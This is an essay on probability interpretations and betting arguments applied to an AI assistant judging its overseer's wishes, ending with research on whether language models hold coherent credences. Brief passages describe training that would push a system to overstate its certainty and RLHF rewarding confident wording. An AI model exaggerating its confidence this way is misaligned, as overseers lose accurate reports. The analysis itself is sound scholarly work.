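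The blog post *Conditional probabilities and Humphreys' Paradox* replies more usefully that propensities belong to a whole set-up. A die toss has a propensity to produce a two and a propensity to produce an even number, and dividing the first by the second gives the probability of a two given an even number. Both propensities run forwards in time, because the toss comes before either result. The same division would work for the overseer if one set-up produced both her preference and her pick.

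### Drawing an overseer from a population

A lottery would be such a set-up. If 80 per cent of users want to be asked and someone picks a user at random, the draw has a propensity of 0.8 to yield one who does. The prior p is then the share of users who want to be asked, which anyone could check by counting.

This makes the 0.8 a fact about the draw. Once the draw is over, the person selected has a settled preference, and Lewis's objection applies to her as before. Usually there was no draw. The overseer may be using the assistant because a hospital bought the software and a manager put her on the rota. Without a random draw, there is only a frequency, which describes the users as a group and needn't reflect any tendency.

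It also depends on which users one counts. Suppose that 80 per cent of all users want to be asked, as do 95 per cent of clinicians and 60 per cent of night-shift staff. These figures and the head counts below are invented. The overseer is a clinician who works nights, so she belongs to all three groups.

The narrowest group is night-shift clinicians, but the three percentages don't determine what share of them want to be asked. Suppose there are 10,000 users, including 1,600 clinicians and 500 night-shift staff, with 65 people in both groups. Eighty clinicians don't want to be asked. All 65 night-shift clinicians could be among those 80, which would make the share zero, or all 80 could work days, which would make it 100 per cent. If being a clinician and working nights are independent among the people who want to be asked, and also among those who don't, then 57 of the 65 want to be asked,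 or 88 per cent, but the three percentages don't support that assumption. Hans Reichenbach advised drawing no conclusion in such cases until one has data on the overlap.

Surveying the 65 would settle their share, but there is no obvious reason to stop at that class. It could be narrowed to those who have lost a folder, then to those who lost one recently. As the class gets narrower, its members resemble her more closely, but there are fewer of them to count. Eventually she is the only member, and the share is 1 or 0.

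Philosophers call this the reference class problem. They often present it as an objection to frequency theories, but Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations also face it. He thinks the versions that avoid it do so by being too uninformative, and leave unclear why probability should guide anyone's actions. For propensities, the difficulty is deciding which features of a situation belong to the set-up.

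Hájek divides the problem in two. The metaphysical part is which number is the real probability that she wants to be asked. He dissolves it by treating conditional probability as basic. There is a probability given that she is a user, another given that she is a clinician and a third given that she works nights, and no further fact about which is *the* probability. The epistemological part, which Hájek concedes remains, is which of these numbers someone should reason and act on. Calling the number a credence wouldn't remove this part either, since the assistant would still have to decide how much weight to give each group. In medicine, Jonathan Fuller has proposed reading probabilities for individual patients as credences. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that the proposal misidentifies the real issue and so doesn't solve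 it.

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, denies that this is a problem. He thinks that every probability is the output of some prediction method, and that people should choose a method whose predictions add up correctly over the cases they care about. A developer choosing one default setting for all users would use the 80 per cent figure, while someone setting up the clinicians' computers would use 95 per cent.

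This is a good answer for people who make policies for groups. It's weaker for an assistant that serves one night-shift clinician, because it's unclear which other cases should matter to her. Höltgen accepts that a method can't be expected to give the right results over a handful of high-stakes decisions, and suggests justifying policies rather than single acts. He also says that such probabilities are not properties of people, which concedes much of the original objection.

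### Treating the preference as a habit

Another repair is to say that the preference itself is a propensity. In 1910, Charles Peirce explained a die's probabilities by saying that it has a "would-be", a property "quite analogous to any habit that a man might have" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). One can reverse the comparison and treat the overseer's preference as a habit of choosing. If its strength is 0.8, she will say yes about eight times in ten when the assistant offers to ask before deleting. Lewis's argument is no obstacle because, although her habit is settled, her next answer lies in the future and is still open.

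The 0.8 now describes the overseer's answers, as the probability that someone who wavers makes a particular choice. The overseer in the file example doesn't waver, so the repair doesn't apply to her.

What the overseer wants is also different from how often she says yes, since she may misread the question or answer in a hurry. Suárez, in *The Chances of Propensities*, distinguishes a propensity from the chances that display it, and represents those chances by indexed probability functions. On this view, a single preference could lead the overseer to say yes 97 per cent of the time when she is rested and 80 per cent of the time at the end of a night shift. Neither rate is the probability that she has that preference. *Propensities and pragmatism* goes further, answering Humphreys by denying that propensities are probabilities and returning to Peirce's idea of a disposition.

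Where the disposition is located matters in practice. Peirce put this disposition, which he called a "would-be", in the die itself, while Popper put it in the whole arrangement for throwing the die. On Popper's view, the overseer's 0.8 depends partly on how the assistant words its question, so a developer could change the number by redesigning a dialogue box, even if the overseer's wishes stayed the same.

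### Putting the chance in the procedure

The most successful repair treats the overseer's preference as fixed and the collection of evidence about it as the chance process. Statisticians have worked out this idea in detail for confidence intervals.

Suppose the overseer wants to be asked about any batch of more than θ files, where θ is fixed but unknown. When the assistant asks her for θ, she gives a rough figure, Y. Her error is normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10 files (again, the figures are invented). The assistant reports the interval from Y − 12.8 to Y + 12.8. If θ is 50 and she says 60, the interval runs from 47.2 to 72.8 and contains θ. If she says 35, it runs from 22.2 to 47.8 and misses θ.

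The interval contains θ exactly when her error is no more than 12.8 files in either direction, which happens 80 per cent of the time. The value of θ has dropped out of the calculation, so the rate is the same whether her threshold is 50 files or 500. The general formula is

P_θ(θ in CI(Y)) = γ

CI(Y) is the interval computed from the data, and γ is its coverage, here 0.8. The subscript means that θ stays fixed while Y varies. This coverage is a real probability that concerns a settled preference, and it requires no prior or population of overseers.

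However, γ belongs to the procedure. Jerzy Neyman, who developed confidence intervals in the 1930s, held that it does not apply to the particular interval the procedure produces. Pawitan, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets*, describe this as the orthodox frequentist view. Once the overseer has said 60, the interval from 47.2 to 72.8 either contains her threshold or doesn't, and a frequentist assigns no probability to whether it does. Dawid points out that statisticians nearly always explain a procedure's error rates by imagining many repetitions, although one could also read such a rate as the chance of error in a single application. Lewis would allow that reading until the overseer answers. Pawitan and colleagues also give a case in which the data make it certain that an interval with 78 per cent coverage contains the true value.

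The same thing happens when a trained assistant gives yes-or-no verdicts. With random sampling switched off, a network with fixed weights should return the same verdict every time it gets the same evidence, so for one overseer and one body of evidence it is either always right or always wrong. Lewis also held that chance is incompatible with determinism, a claim that *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* lists beside his claim about the past. To find a tendency of 0.8, a developer has to let something vary, such as the annotators who supplied the training data, the messages the overseer happened to leave, or the overseer herself. Each choice defines a different set-up, perhaps with a different success rate, so the reference class problem arises again for procedures.

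A success rate for verdicts may also lack the best feature of coverage, that it holds at every value of θ. Suppose the assistant's verdict is right for 90 per cent of overseers who want to be asked and 40 per cent of those who don't. If 80 per cent want to be asked, it is right (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.4) = 80 per cent of the time. If only half want to be asked, the rate falls to 65 per cent. A developer who advertises this procedure as 80 per cent reliable is therefore assuming a particular mix of overseers. Even with that mix, the verdict that an overseer doesn't want to be asked is wrong half the time, and the assistant would delete her files on the basis of that verdict.

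Where a procedure does have the same coverage at every value, the propensity reading has a considerable strength, because people with different priors can agree on the coverage and test it. The two developers who began with priors of 0.2 and 0.8 ended up at 0.43 and 0.92 after seeing the same pick, and they can't tell from the pick whose prior was right. But if they accept the description of the overseer's errors, they can agree that the interval procedure has 80 per cent coverage. Pawitan and colleagues note that the long-run rate also holds across different experiments, each with its own true value. The developers could therefore test the claim by running the procedure once on each of 1,000 overseers and finding out their real thresholds through longer interviews. About 800 of the intervals should contain the right threshold, with a standard deviation of about 13. If only 700 did, both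 developers would have to conclude that the procedure didn't work as described, whatever their priors.

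## Which reading permits betting at the stated odds?

The two developers can agree that the interval procedure has 80 per cent coverage without committing themselves to paying 80 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the interval the assistant has just produced from one overseer's answer is correct. Ramsey and de Finetti explained degrees of belief partly through bets, so credence seems the natural reading for anyone who wants to pay that price. But their argument constrains how a set of prices must fit together, and leaves any single price almost unconstrained.

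### A loss whatever she prefers

Let A again be the question asked before deleting the files and B the note that they are gone. The overseer prefers exactly one of them. The system gives 0.8 to the claim that she prefers A and 0.3 to the claim that she prefers B, and it trades at those prices. An opponent sells it a ticket on each claim for a total of $1.10. The ticket on the true claim pays a dollar and the other pays nothing, so the system loses 10 cents whatever she prefers, and the opponent needs to know nothing about her. If the prices had been 0.6 and 0.3, the opponent would have bought both tickets from the system for 90 cents and collected a dollar.

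The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general result in terms of betting quotients, which are prices divided by the sum at stake. If a set of betting quotients breaks the probability axioms, some set of bets at those quotients guarantees one side a net loss. In 1955, Kemeny and Lehman independently proved the converse, that if the quotients obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those quotients guarantees a loss.

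The system could avoid the loss by refusing to bet. Alan Hájek also points out that incoherent prices create opportunities for a certain gain, since an opponent who bought both tickets from the system at those prices would hand it 10 cents. So the argument can't just be that incoherence costs money. Ramsey objected that an incoherent person's choices would depend on the exact form in which someone offered the options. The system in the example would pay $1.10 for two tickets that together are worth exactly a dollar, though it would presumably not pay $1.10 for a dollar. That inconsistency seems to be a fault even if nobody exploits it.

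Coherence is still a weak requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that it would allow someone to be certain that a particular sentence rules the universe. A Bradley-Terry reward model passes the test in the file example automatically, because its probabilities for "A over B" and "B over A" always sum to 1, whatever it has learned. Researchers have to test separately whether the probabilities that language models state in words are coherent.

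The fair price of a ticket also depends on what the ticket is about. For the overseer who wavers but values A more, 70 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if her next pick is A. Someone who also charged 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if she values A more would lose 30 cents on it, because she does value A more. Both sets of prices could be coherent.

### Two reports from one overseer

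A price can also be bad because it ignores something in the data. An example from Pawitan and colleagues, adapted here to an overseer, has an interval with 78 per cent coverage that is sometimes certain to contain the true value. Suppose the number of questions she will tolerate from the assistant in a day is a fixed whole number, θ. She reports it on two separate occasions, and each report is equally likely to be θ − 1, θ or θ + 1. The assistant's interval runs from the lower report to the higher one.

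There are nine equally likely pairs of reports. The interval misses θ only if both reports are one too low or both are one too high, so it contains θ in 7/9 of cases. But the rate depends heavily on how far apart the reports are.

| Gap between the reports | Share of all cases | Interval contains θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/9 | 1/3 of the time |
| 1 | 4/9 | always |
| 2 | 2/9 | always |

If she says 3 and then 5, her tolerance must be 4. If she says 3 both times, her tolerance could be 2, 3 or 4, and the interval contains only 3.

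Suppose the assistant buys and sells tickets on its intervals at 7/9 of a dollar. This price is fair before she makes any reports, because anyone who bought a ticket in every round would break even in the long run. After she reports, an opponent can exploit it. When the reports are equal, he can sell the assistant a ticket, and the assistant loses 7/9 − 1/3 = 4/9 of a dollar on average. When they differ, he can buy a ticket from the assistant and gain 2/9 of a dollar every time. His average gain over all rounds is (1/3 × 4/9) + (2/3 × 2/9) = 8/27 of a dollar, or about 30 cents.

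The assistant could set a price of 2/9 on the claim that the interval misses θ. Its prices would then be coherent, so Ramsey and de Finetti's argument would give no reason to reject them.

Someone who treats all values of θ as equally likely beforehand avoids the mistake. After two reports of 3, the values 2, 3 and 4 are equally probable, so her credence that the interval contains θ is 1/3, which matches the coverage among cases with equal reports. But this agreement depends on the flat prior. If tolerances of 3 were three times as common as tolerances of 2 or of 4, her credence would be 3/5.

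### Relevant subsets

Statisticians have studied this kind of mistake since the 1950s. Casella, in *Conditional Inference from Confidence Sets*, traces the idea to Ronald Fisher, who thought a probability statement suspect if one could recognise some subset of cases in which a different value should hold. In 1959 Robert Buehler turned this into a criterion based on bets. A set R of possible data is a relevant subset if there is some ε greater than zero for which

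P_θ(θ in CI(Y) | Y in R) ≤ γ − ε for every θ,

or for which the probability is at least γ + ε for every θ. Here γ is the stated coverage. Equal reports form a relevant subset with ε = 4/9, because the interval contains θ in one-third of those cases whether her tolerance is 3 or 30.

The condition has to hold for every θ because the opponent doesn't know θ. Suppose he looked only at cases where both reports were 3. The interval would be certain to contain θ if θ were 3 and certain to miss it if θ were 2 or 4, so he wouldn't know which side of the bet to take.

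Robinson (1979), in *Conditional Properties of Statistical Procedures*, set out more general definitions. In the version that Casella reviews, the opponent chooses a betting function k, which takes values between −1 and 1. Its sign gives the side he takes and its size gives the stake. The function is relevant if

E_θ[(I − γ) k(Y)] ≥ ε E_θ|k(Y)| for every θ,

where I is 1 if the interval contains θ and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, the opponent's k is −1 when the reports are equal and +1 when they differ, which gives 8/27 on the left and ε on the right. If the inequality holds only with ε = 0, the function is called semirelevant.

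Casella also describes an example by the statistician Debabrata Basu in which the data have nothing to do with the unknown quantity. In a version for a yes-or-no preference, the assistant ignores the overseer and draws a random number to choose its report. In 90 per cent of cases it reports that she either wants to be asked or doesn't, in 5 per cent that she wants to be asked, and in 5 per cent that she doesn't. Whatever she prefers, the report is true 95 per cent of the time. But when the assistant gives a definite answer, it is right only half the time, and anyone who pays 95 cents for a ticket on that answer loses 45 cents on average. So coverage alone is no evidence that an assistant has learned anything about its overseer.

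Relevant subsets also occur in ordinary statistics. Student's t interval is the standard confidence interval for an average when the spread of the data is unknown. Lawrence Brown showed in 1967 that when the sample average is small compared with the sample's spread, this interval contains the true average more often than its stated level, whatever the true average and spread are. The stated level is then too low, which is the safer error. Robinson (1976) proved that nobody can bet that the stated levels are too high and expect to gain for every true average and spread.

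Fraser (1977), in *Confidence, Posterior Probability, and the Buehler Example*, criticised the usual way of using bets to assess confidence levels and proposed a more balanced procedure. Under that procedure, Buehler's betting strategies face large losses.

Posteriors based on proper priors, meaning priors whose probabilities sum to 1, have no relevant subsets, or even semirelevant ones. If a bettor prices each bet at the posterior probability, its expected gain is zero under the bettor's own prior, so an opponent who gains at some values of θ must lose at others. This is true whether or not the prior is sensible. However, Casella notes that intervals based on proper priors can't keep a coverage guarantee at every θ.

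### Pricing an interval after the overseer has answered

Pawitan and colleagues call a confidence level "epistemic" if someone could use it as a betting price after seeing the data. Their test extends Ramsey and de Finetti's argument by adding a betting market of many intelligent players who see the same data and know how the data arise. After two reports of 3, those players would settle on a price of 1/3 for a ticket on the interval. If the assistant still pays 7/9, an opponent can buy a ticket in the market, sell it to the assistant and keep 4/9 of a dollar whatever θ turns out to be. Buehler's opponent has to repeat his bets to be confident of a gain, but an opponent with access to a market needs only one pair of reports.

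Their theorem is about a curve over the possible values of θ, called the full confidence density:

c(θ) ∝ c₀(θ) × L(θ; y)

L is the likelihood, which measures how well each value of θ predicts all the observed data. The other factor, c₀, acts as a prior, but the statistician derives it from the interval procedure rather than from opinions about θ. The price of an interval is the area under the curve between its ends. The paper proves that prices set this way have no relevant subsets under certain technical conditions. In particular, the procedure must use a continuous statistic whose quantiles increase with θ, c₀ must be well behaved, and the intervals must not extend to infinity for ordinary data.

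The coverage can then serve as the price whenever it equals that area. This happens if the procedure uses a sufficient statistic, a single number that contains all the information in the data about θ. If there isn't one, the statistician can often get the same result by calculating coverage separately for each value of an ancillary statistic, a feature of the data whose distribution doesn't depend on θ. The gap between the overseer's two reports is ancillary because its chances of being 0, 1 or 2 don't depend on her tolerance. Taking the gap into account gives prices of 1/3 and 1, and according to the paper, no further relevant subset remains.

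The theorem also applies to the earlier interval for the overseer's file threshold, which ran from 47.2 to 72.8 after she answered 60. Her answer is a sufficient statistic, so the 80 per cent coverage can set the betting odds for this interval. An orthodox frequentist's refusal to attach the 80 per cent to it looks too strict. The credence based on a flat prior is also 0.8, so the readings give the same odds here.

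Part of the authors' motivation is disputed. They had argued earlier that confidence is a kind of likelihood and therefore leaves no information in the data for an opponent to exploit. *Comments on Confidence as Likelihood by Pawitan and Lee in Statistical Science* replies that they used the wrong extension of likelihood. The theorem's proof doesn't seem to need the disputed claim, though the theorem loses some intuitive support without it.

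### Does a neural network meet the conditions?

The theorem assumes that everyone knows the statistical model, meaning the probability of each possible answer at each value of θ. It also assumes that the players in the market have the same information. Both assumptions are hard to meet, even in the simple example with the files.

Suppose an opponent has records showing that overseers' thresholds are normally distributed with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10. He combines this with the answer of 60, whose error also has a standard deviation of 10, and gets a distribution centred on 45 with a standard deviation of about 7. The probability that the threshold lies between 47.2 and 72.8 is 0.38. If he sold tickets at 80 cents, he would gain an average of 42 cents per ticket across all overseers who answer 60. This is consistent with the theorem, because he would lose to any overseer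 whose threshold was 60, and a relevant subset has to give him an advantage at every θ. Pawitan and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting the information to the observed data and the model. They accept that there can be no equilibrium price when players know they have different information.

A preference-trained network is further from meeting the conditions. The closest it has to a known model is the Bradley-Terry formula, which fits badly when people always answer the same comparison the same way or when a group is divided. Much of the network's evidence about an overseer may come from her old messages, and nobody can specify how probable those messages would be given each thing she might want. The theorem also mainly covers one unknown number. It extends to several if the intervals for all of them are bounded, but an interval for one reward gap usually leaves the network's other weights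 unrestricted, just as the t interval leaves the spread of the data unrestricted.

Networks can also discard information that an opponent would use. The reward model discussed earlier gives 0.7 to every folder, although the overseer always wants to be asked about financial records and never about anything else. If seven folders in ten contain financial records, the figure is right on average. But someone who knows the overseer's rule and can read the folder names could buy tickets on the financial folders and sell tickets on the others, gaining an average of (0.7 × 0.3) + (0.3 × 0.7) = 42 cents per folder. Retraining the network to use folder names would remove this opportunity, but there is no general way to check that no similar ones remain.

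There is no market either, because hardly anyone would trade tickets on one woman's views about file deletion, and the few colleagues who might would know very different things about her. Without a market price, only the requirement of coherence and Buehler and Robinson's long-run test remain.

A developer could still meet the modelling condition in a narrow part of the system. The developer might use longer interviews to measure the errors in overseers' numerical answers, and the assistant could then ask every overseer for a number and calculate the interval with a textbook formula. For most other claims about what an overseer wants, it is better to bet on a credence based on all the system's information about her, including how common her sort of preference is. Coverage and population frequencies are evidence for that credence, and sometimes they determine it. But whether it is sensible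 to offer bets at the corresponding odds depends on who would take the other side.

### When the overseer takes the other side

The overseer knows what she wants, so she can profit at any price between 0 and 1. If the system trades at 0.8 and she would rather be asked, she buys a ticket and gains 20 cents. If she wouldn't, she sells one and gains 80 cents. By its own credence of 0.8, the system's expected loss is (0.8 × 20) + (0.2 × 80) = 32 cents.

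This resembles a Dutch book, since her preference is already settled and the system is certain to lose. The *Dutch Book Arguments* entry considers a similar worry about anyone who gives a known truth a probability below 1. One reply is to count only losses that don't depend on contingent facts, and another is to count only those that an opponent can inflict by a mechanical recipe. The seller of the two tickets for $1.10 had such a recipe and needed only the system's prices to follow it. The overseer has to use her knowledge of her own preference, which is a contingent fact. So the system's loss to her doesn't show that its credences are incoherent.

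It doesn't favour one of the other readings either. Someone who peeks at the covered coin can beat a price of 50 cents, whether the person offering it thinks of the one-half as a credence, a frequency or a propensity of the toss. These losses do show that a credence shouldn't be a standing offer to trade with anyone, because an offer to trade can itself be evidence. If the overseer asks to buy a ticket on A at 80 cents, the system should conclude that she almost certainly prefers A, and stop selling.

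De Finetti's definition partly guards against dishonest pricing. The person has to name a price for a sum that may be positive or negative, so she doesn't know whether she will end up buying or selling, and has no reason to shade the price either way. This works if the opponent knows no more than she does. It fails badly if the opponent knows the answer. Suppose the system must post a price q to the overseer and its credence is 0.8. Its expected loss is

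0.8(1 − q) + 0.2q = 0.8 − 0.6q

This falls to 20 cents as q rises to 1. A system that wanted to lose as little as possible would claim to be certain, although it isn't. The same entry describes a similar case, in which someone must post odds on a statement that she knows is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood. She may do better to post 1 or 0, even though her evidence supports something in between. A developer who rewarded a system for its winnings against overseers would therefore be training it to exaggerate its certainty.

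Most of an assistant's decisions are made in less hostile conditions. When it deletes a folder without asking, the overseer already has a preference about that folder, which she didn't choose in response to the assistant's credence. If the assistant is well calibrated, the judgments it makes with a credence of 0.8 will be right about eight times in ten. The problem returns if an informed person controls which cases reach the assistant. For example, a colleague who wants some of the overseer's files gone, and knows which deletions she would object to, could submit only the folders that the assistant is likely to misjudge.

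### Separate prices for buying and selling

One defence is to stop quoting a single price. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a person whose probability is imprecise may ask more to sell a ticket than they would pay to buy one, or may refuse to bet at all. For the overseer who picked A seven times in ten, the set of priors considered earlier gave a probability between 0.58 and 0.75 that she would pick A next. An assistant with this range could buy a ticket on A for 58 cents or less, sell one for 75 cents or more, and decline to trade at prices in between.

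If 0.8 and 0.3 are only the system's selling prices for the tickets on A and B, someone who buys both pays it $1.10 and collects $1, so the system gains 10 cents. The prices are a mistake only if the system is also willing to buy at them, because it could then lose 10 cents by buying both tickets. A system that quotes prices should therefore make clear whether they are buying prices, selling prices, or both.

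The range gives little protection against the overseer, though. If she knows what she will pick, she can still buy at 75 cents or sell at 58. The only range that stops her has a buying price of 0 and a selling price of $1, which means never trading. The assistant can refuse to trade, but it can't avoid a decision about the folder, because doing nothing is in effect deciding to keep it.

Some philosophers would loosen the connection between credences and bets. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, points out that Dutch book arguments connect beliefs to preferences, which aren't clearly part of the subject of rational belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a hypothetical Zen monk who has beliefs but no desires, and so has no reason to accept any bet. It also mentions a man in Britain who bet during the solar eclipse of August 1999 that the world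 would end. He stood to win a million pounds but couldn't have spent it, so the price he paid is weak evidence of how likely he thought the end was.

A ticket on the overseer's preferences can have a similar defect. Suppose someone holds a ticket that pays a dollar if she would rather not be asked questions. He may have to ask her in order to collect. If this would irritate her enough, the nuisance could outweigh the dollar, and he might value the ticket at less than his credence. Betting odds seem to be a good guide to credence when the stakes are small, the payment doesn't interfere with what the bet is about, and nobody on the other side knows more. Otherwise, a rational person's betting odds can differ from their credence.

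### Backing a forecast about one person

In *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions*, Zhao and Ermon (2020) use bets for a different purpose, to let people rely on forecasts that may be wrong about them individually. Their example is a medical service that predicts whether a product will work for a patient called Alice. She gains $10 if it works and loses $2 if it doesn't. The service gives it a 50 per cent chance of working, so she can expect to gain $4 by using it, but she can't tell whether that forecast is right for her.

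The service should be willing to accept a bet that is fair at its own probability. Alice therefore offers to pay it $6 if the product works, in return for $6 if it doesn't. She ends up with $4 either way, so she can decide as if the forecast were correct, and the service bears the cost if it isn't. If the true chance is only 10 per cent, the service loses $4.80 on average.

In the general scheme, the forecaster announces a probability μ and a margin c, and the person chooses a stake b. Her payment is

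b(Y − μ) − |b|c

where Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. She sets b equal to her loss if the event happens minus her loss if it doesn't. For Alice this is −10 − 2 = −12, which produces the $6 payments when c is zero. With a margin of 0.05 she would be left with $3.40 either way. The margin is a gap between buying and selling prices. In effect, the forecaster buys tickets at μ − c and sells them at μ + c.

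The forecaster can be wrong about Alice as long as it doesn't lose money on average across everyone. But she might already know the product won't work and bet only to collect the $6. Zhao and Ermon deal with this by adjusting the margin after each round, widening it if the forecaster has been losing money and narrowing it if it has been winning. They prove that the forecaster's average gain or loss tends to zero if the stakes are bounded, even when the bettors are malicious and well informed. Their bound on this average is proportional to the fourth root of (log T)/T after T bets, so going from 10,000 bets to a million reduces it only by a factor of about three. In their experiments, the losses usually approached zero faster than with simpler ways of setting the margin.

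They also simulated an airline that sells delay insurance priced at its own forecast probabilities, using a small neural network and the 2015 flight records of one large American carrier. Some simulated passengers assumed the worst about any forecast they couldn't check. The insurance made these passengers more willing to fly, which raised both the airline's revenue and the combined benefit to the airline and its passengers. The passengers' preferences were invented, so the simulation illustrates the mechanism more than it provides evidence about real travellers.

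The scheme partly supports betting on single predictions, but it doesn't make the individual probabilities correct. Zhao and Ermon say that learning correct probabilities for individuals is often impossible, because there is usually only one outcome for each person. They guarantee a property of the whole series of bets, which is closer to a frequency than to a credence about Alice. She can ignore the difference because the service has agreed to pay for its errors.

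An assistant that bets on its overseers' wishes is normally betting against people who know the answer. If every overseer knows her own preference and bets to win, the assistant can stop losing money only by widening the margin until no bet is worth making, and then the scheme provides no insurance. It would work better for someone who relies on the assistant's guess without knowing the answer, such as a manager deciding whether to let it delete a colleague's files. Even then, somebody has to settle the bets. An airline can check when a flight landed, but the manager would need the overseer's own answer, and if she has never formed a view, there may be no basis for a payout.

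## Does a learned system have credences?

An assistant can bet on its credence about an overseer only if it has one. Developers can build a posterior into a reward model, but the assistant's words come from a language model. Researchers routinely describe language models as, say, 75 per cent confident of a claim. They get such figures in three ways, which can produce different numbers for the same claim.

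### Token probabilities, repeated samples and stated confidence

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) illustrates the methods with the claim that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*. The methods apply equally well to the claim that an overseer wants to be asked about deletions.

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into each token's probability of coming next. A researcher can obtain a token probability by entering the question "Does she want to be asked before a deletion?" and reading off the probability that the next token is "Yes".

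To obtain a sample share, the researcher asks the model the same question many times. The model picks each token at random, weighted by the token probabilities, so its answers can vary. If it answers "Yes" in 80 of 100 separate trials, the researcher infers a credence of about 0.8.

To measure stated confidence, the researcher asks the model how confident it is that she wants to be asked, and the model writes a figure such as "80%".

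When answers are one word long and are sampled directly from the model's probabilities, the share of samples giving an answer approaches its token probability as the number of samples grows. But users can change how answers are sampled without changing the network's weights. A setting called temperature divides all the scores by a number T before the model converts them to probabilities, which raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/T. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.8 and "No" has 0.2 when T is 1, so the odds are 4 to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds become 16 to 1 and "Yes" turns up in about 94 per cent of samples. At a temperature of 2, they become 2 to 1 and the share falls to about 67 per cent. Another common setting limits sampling to the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7 and a temperature of 1, only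 "Yes" qualifies, so every sample is "Yes".

Stated confidence can drift further because it is text, and training shapes it like any other text. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that the annotators whose choices are used in RLHF are biased against expressions of uncertainty. A developer who trains on those choices therefore rewards confident wording, whatever happens to the token probabilities.

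### Literal credences

Keeling and Street defend three claims about these practices. Their semantic claim is that scientists who attribute credences to language models generally mean it literally. The attributions can't just be shorthand for token probabilities, because scientists attribute confidence in claims about the world as well as about which word comes next. Scientists also want more than useful numbers. Many say they want honest models, whose reports match their internal states, and they worry that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. That worry presupposes that the model has an internal state for its reports to match.

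Scientists could mean their talk of a model's credences literally and still be wrong. The metaphysical claim is therefore only that language models plausibly have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. Keeling and Street mean credences in the mentalist sense, as real internal states that combine with desires to cause behaviour. Behaviourists, by contrast, treat credences as numbers derived from a pattern of choices. A model's own talk of being confident is poor evidence for the mentalist kind, since training teaches it to imitate people who talk that way. Better evidence comes from probes, small networks that use a model's internal activity to predict, more often than chance, whether a statement is true. However, a probe would also succeed if the model had desires that happened to be stronger for true statements. Even a belief-like state might not come in degrees the way credences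 do.

The epistemic claim is that current measurements may miss a model's credences even if it has them. Sampling at temperature 1 without restrictions removes the distortions described above, but Keeling and Street still see no established mechanism that would make credences show up in the spread of answers. Token probabilities raise a different problem, because some rule has to connect the probabilities of words to credences in propositions.

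Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to "Yes", a combined 0.10 to "yes" and "sure", 0.15 to "No", 0.10 to "probably", and 0.05 to irrelevant tokens. The simplest rule takes the probability of "Yes", which is 0.60. Adding its synonyms gives 0.70. Dividing that by the total for all the affirmative and negative answers gives 0.82. Keeling and Street reject all three rules. The last one discards "probably" along with the irrelevant tokens, although "probably" expresses a valid attitude to the claim. Nobody has a principled way to combine a 10 per cent chance of saying "probably" with a 60 per cent chance of saying "Yes". Rewording the question can also change all these numbers.

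These objections apply more to precise figures than to credences. An assistant that needed only to be more confident than not could proceed on any of the three figures. If its cut-off were 0.75, though, whether it asked would depend on the choice of rule.

### Belief or frequentist risk

Kejriwal (2026), in *Epistemic misalignment in human-AI systems*, offers a rival account that sorts uncertainty into four kinds, according to whether a human or a machine has it and whether it is internal or put into words. Kejriwal argues that people's internal uncertainty is Bayesian credence, which they reach through a grounded, causal understanding and express in hedges. A model's internal uncertainty is frequentist risk, which it arrives at by minimising risk over training data, and its hedges are language that developers have optimised to suit people's preferences. On this account, when a model trained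 with RLHF hedges, people mistake a frequentist penalty for a Bayesian belief.

Risk in this sense is the average penalty over many cases. The account fits token probabilities well, at least before developers apply RLHF. A language model's initial training uses the same penalty as a reward model's, so it pulls the probability of each word towards how often that word follows similar text. On that reading, 0.8 for "Yes" is an estimate of how often writers would say yes at this point.

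How a state came about doesn't settle what it does now. A weather forecaster may have learned her trade by having her forecasts scored, and she still has beliefs about tomorrow's weather. It seems better to ask whether a model's numbers function as credences, that is, whether they are consistent with one another, change properly in response to evidence and guide action.

### Fitting together

The largest recent test of coherence is Andrews and Sarkar's *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026). They gave models a stock's previous 60 daily returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall within a given range. Four basic ranges and their combinations made 14 possible events. In the standard procedure, they asked each question in a separate session, as if it came from a different user. They tested 15 models, including recent ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol,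 on 100 combinations of a stock and a date, with 365,100 elicitations in all.

A computer program then searched for the set of bets at the model's own probabilities that guaranteed the largest profit per unit staked. In one example, a model gave 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to one or the other, which should have been 0.7833. An opponent who stakes a third of a unit on each event, buying the first two bets and selling the third, makes about 0.011 units whatever the stock does. The whole set could be made consistent by moving each probability by at most the amount of the guaranteed profit, and no smaller limit would be enough.

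The average profit ranged from 0.002067 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding could account for at most 0.00005. A model that answered 0.5 to all 14 questions would score 0.25, so the worst result is close to having no probabilities at all. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores (the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0) from 0.1966 to 0.2157, but more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

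Irrelevant remarks in the question could increase GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence about tenfold. The largest increases came when the person asking said that their gut feeling was around 70 per cent, or that they felt really optimistic. Even mentioning that they had had coffee that morning raised it measurably. Across all five runs, 95 per cent of the model's answers were identical, so random variation was not the main cause. When the researchers put all 14 questions in one message, the incoherence almost disappeared.

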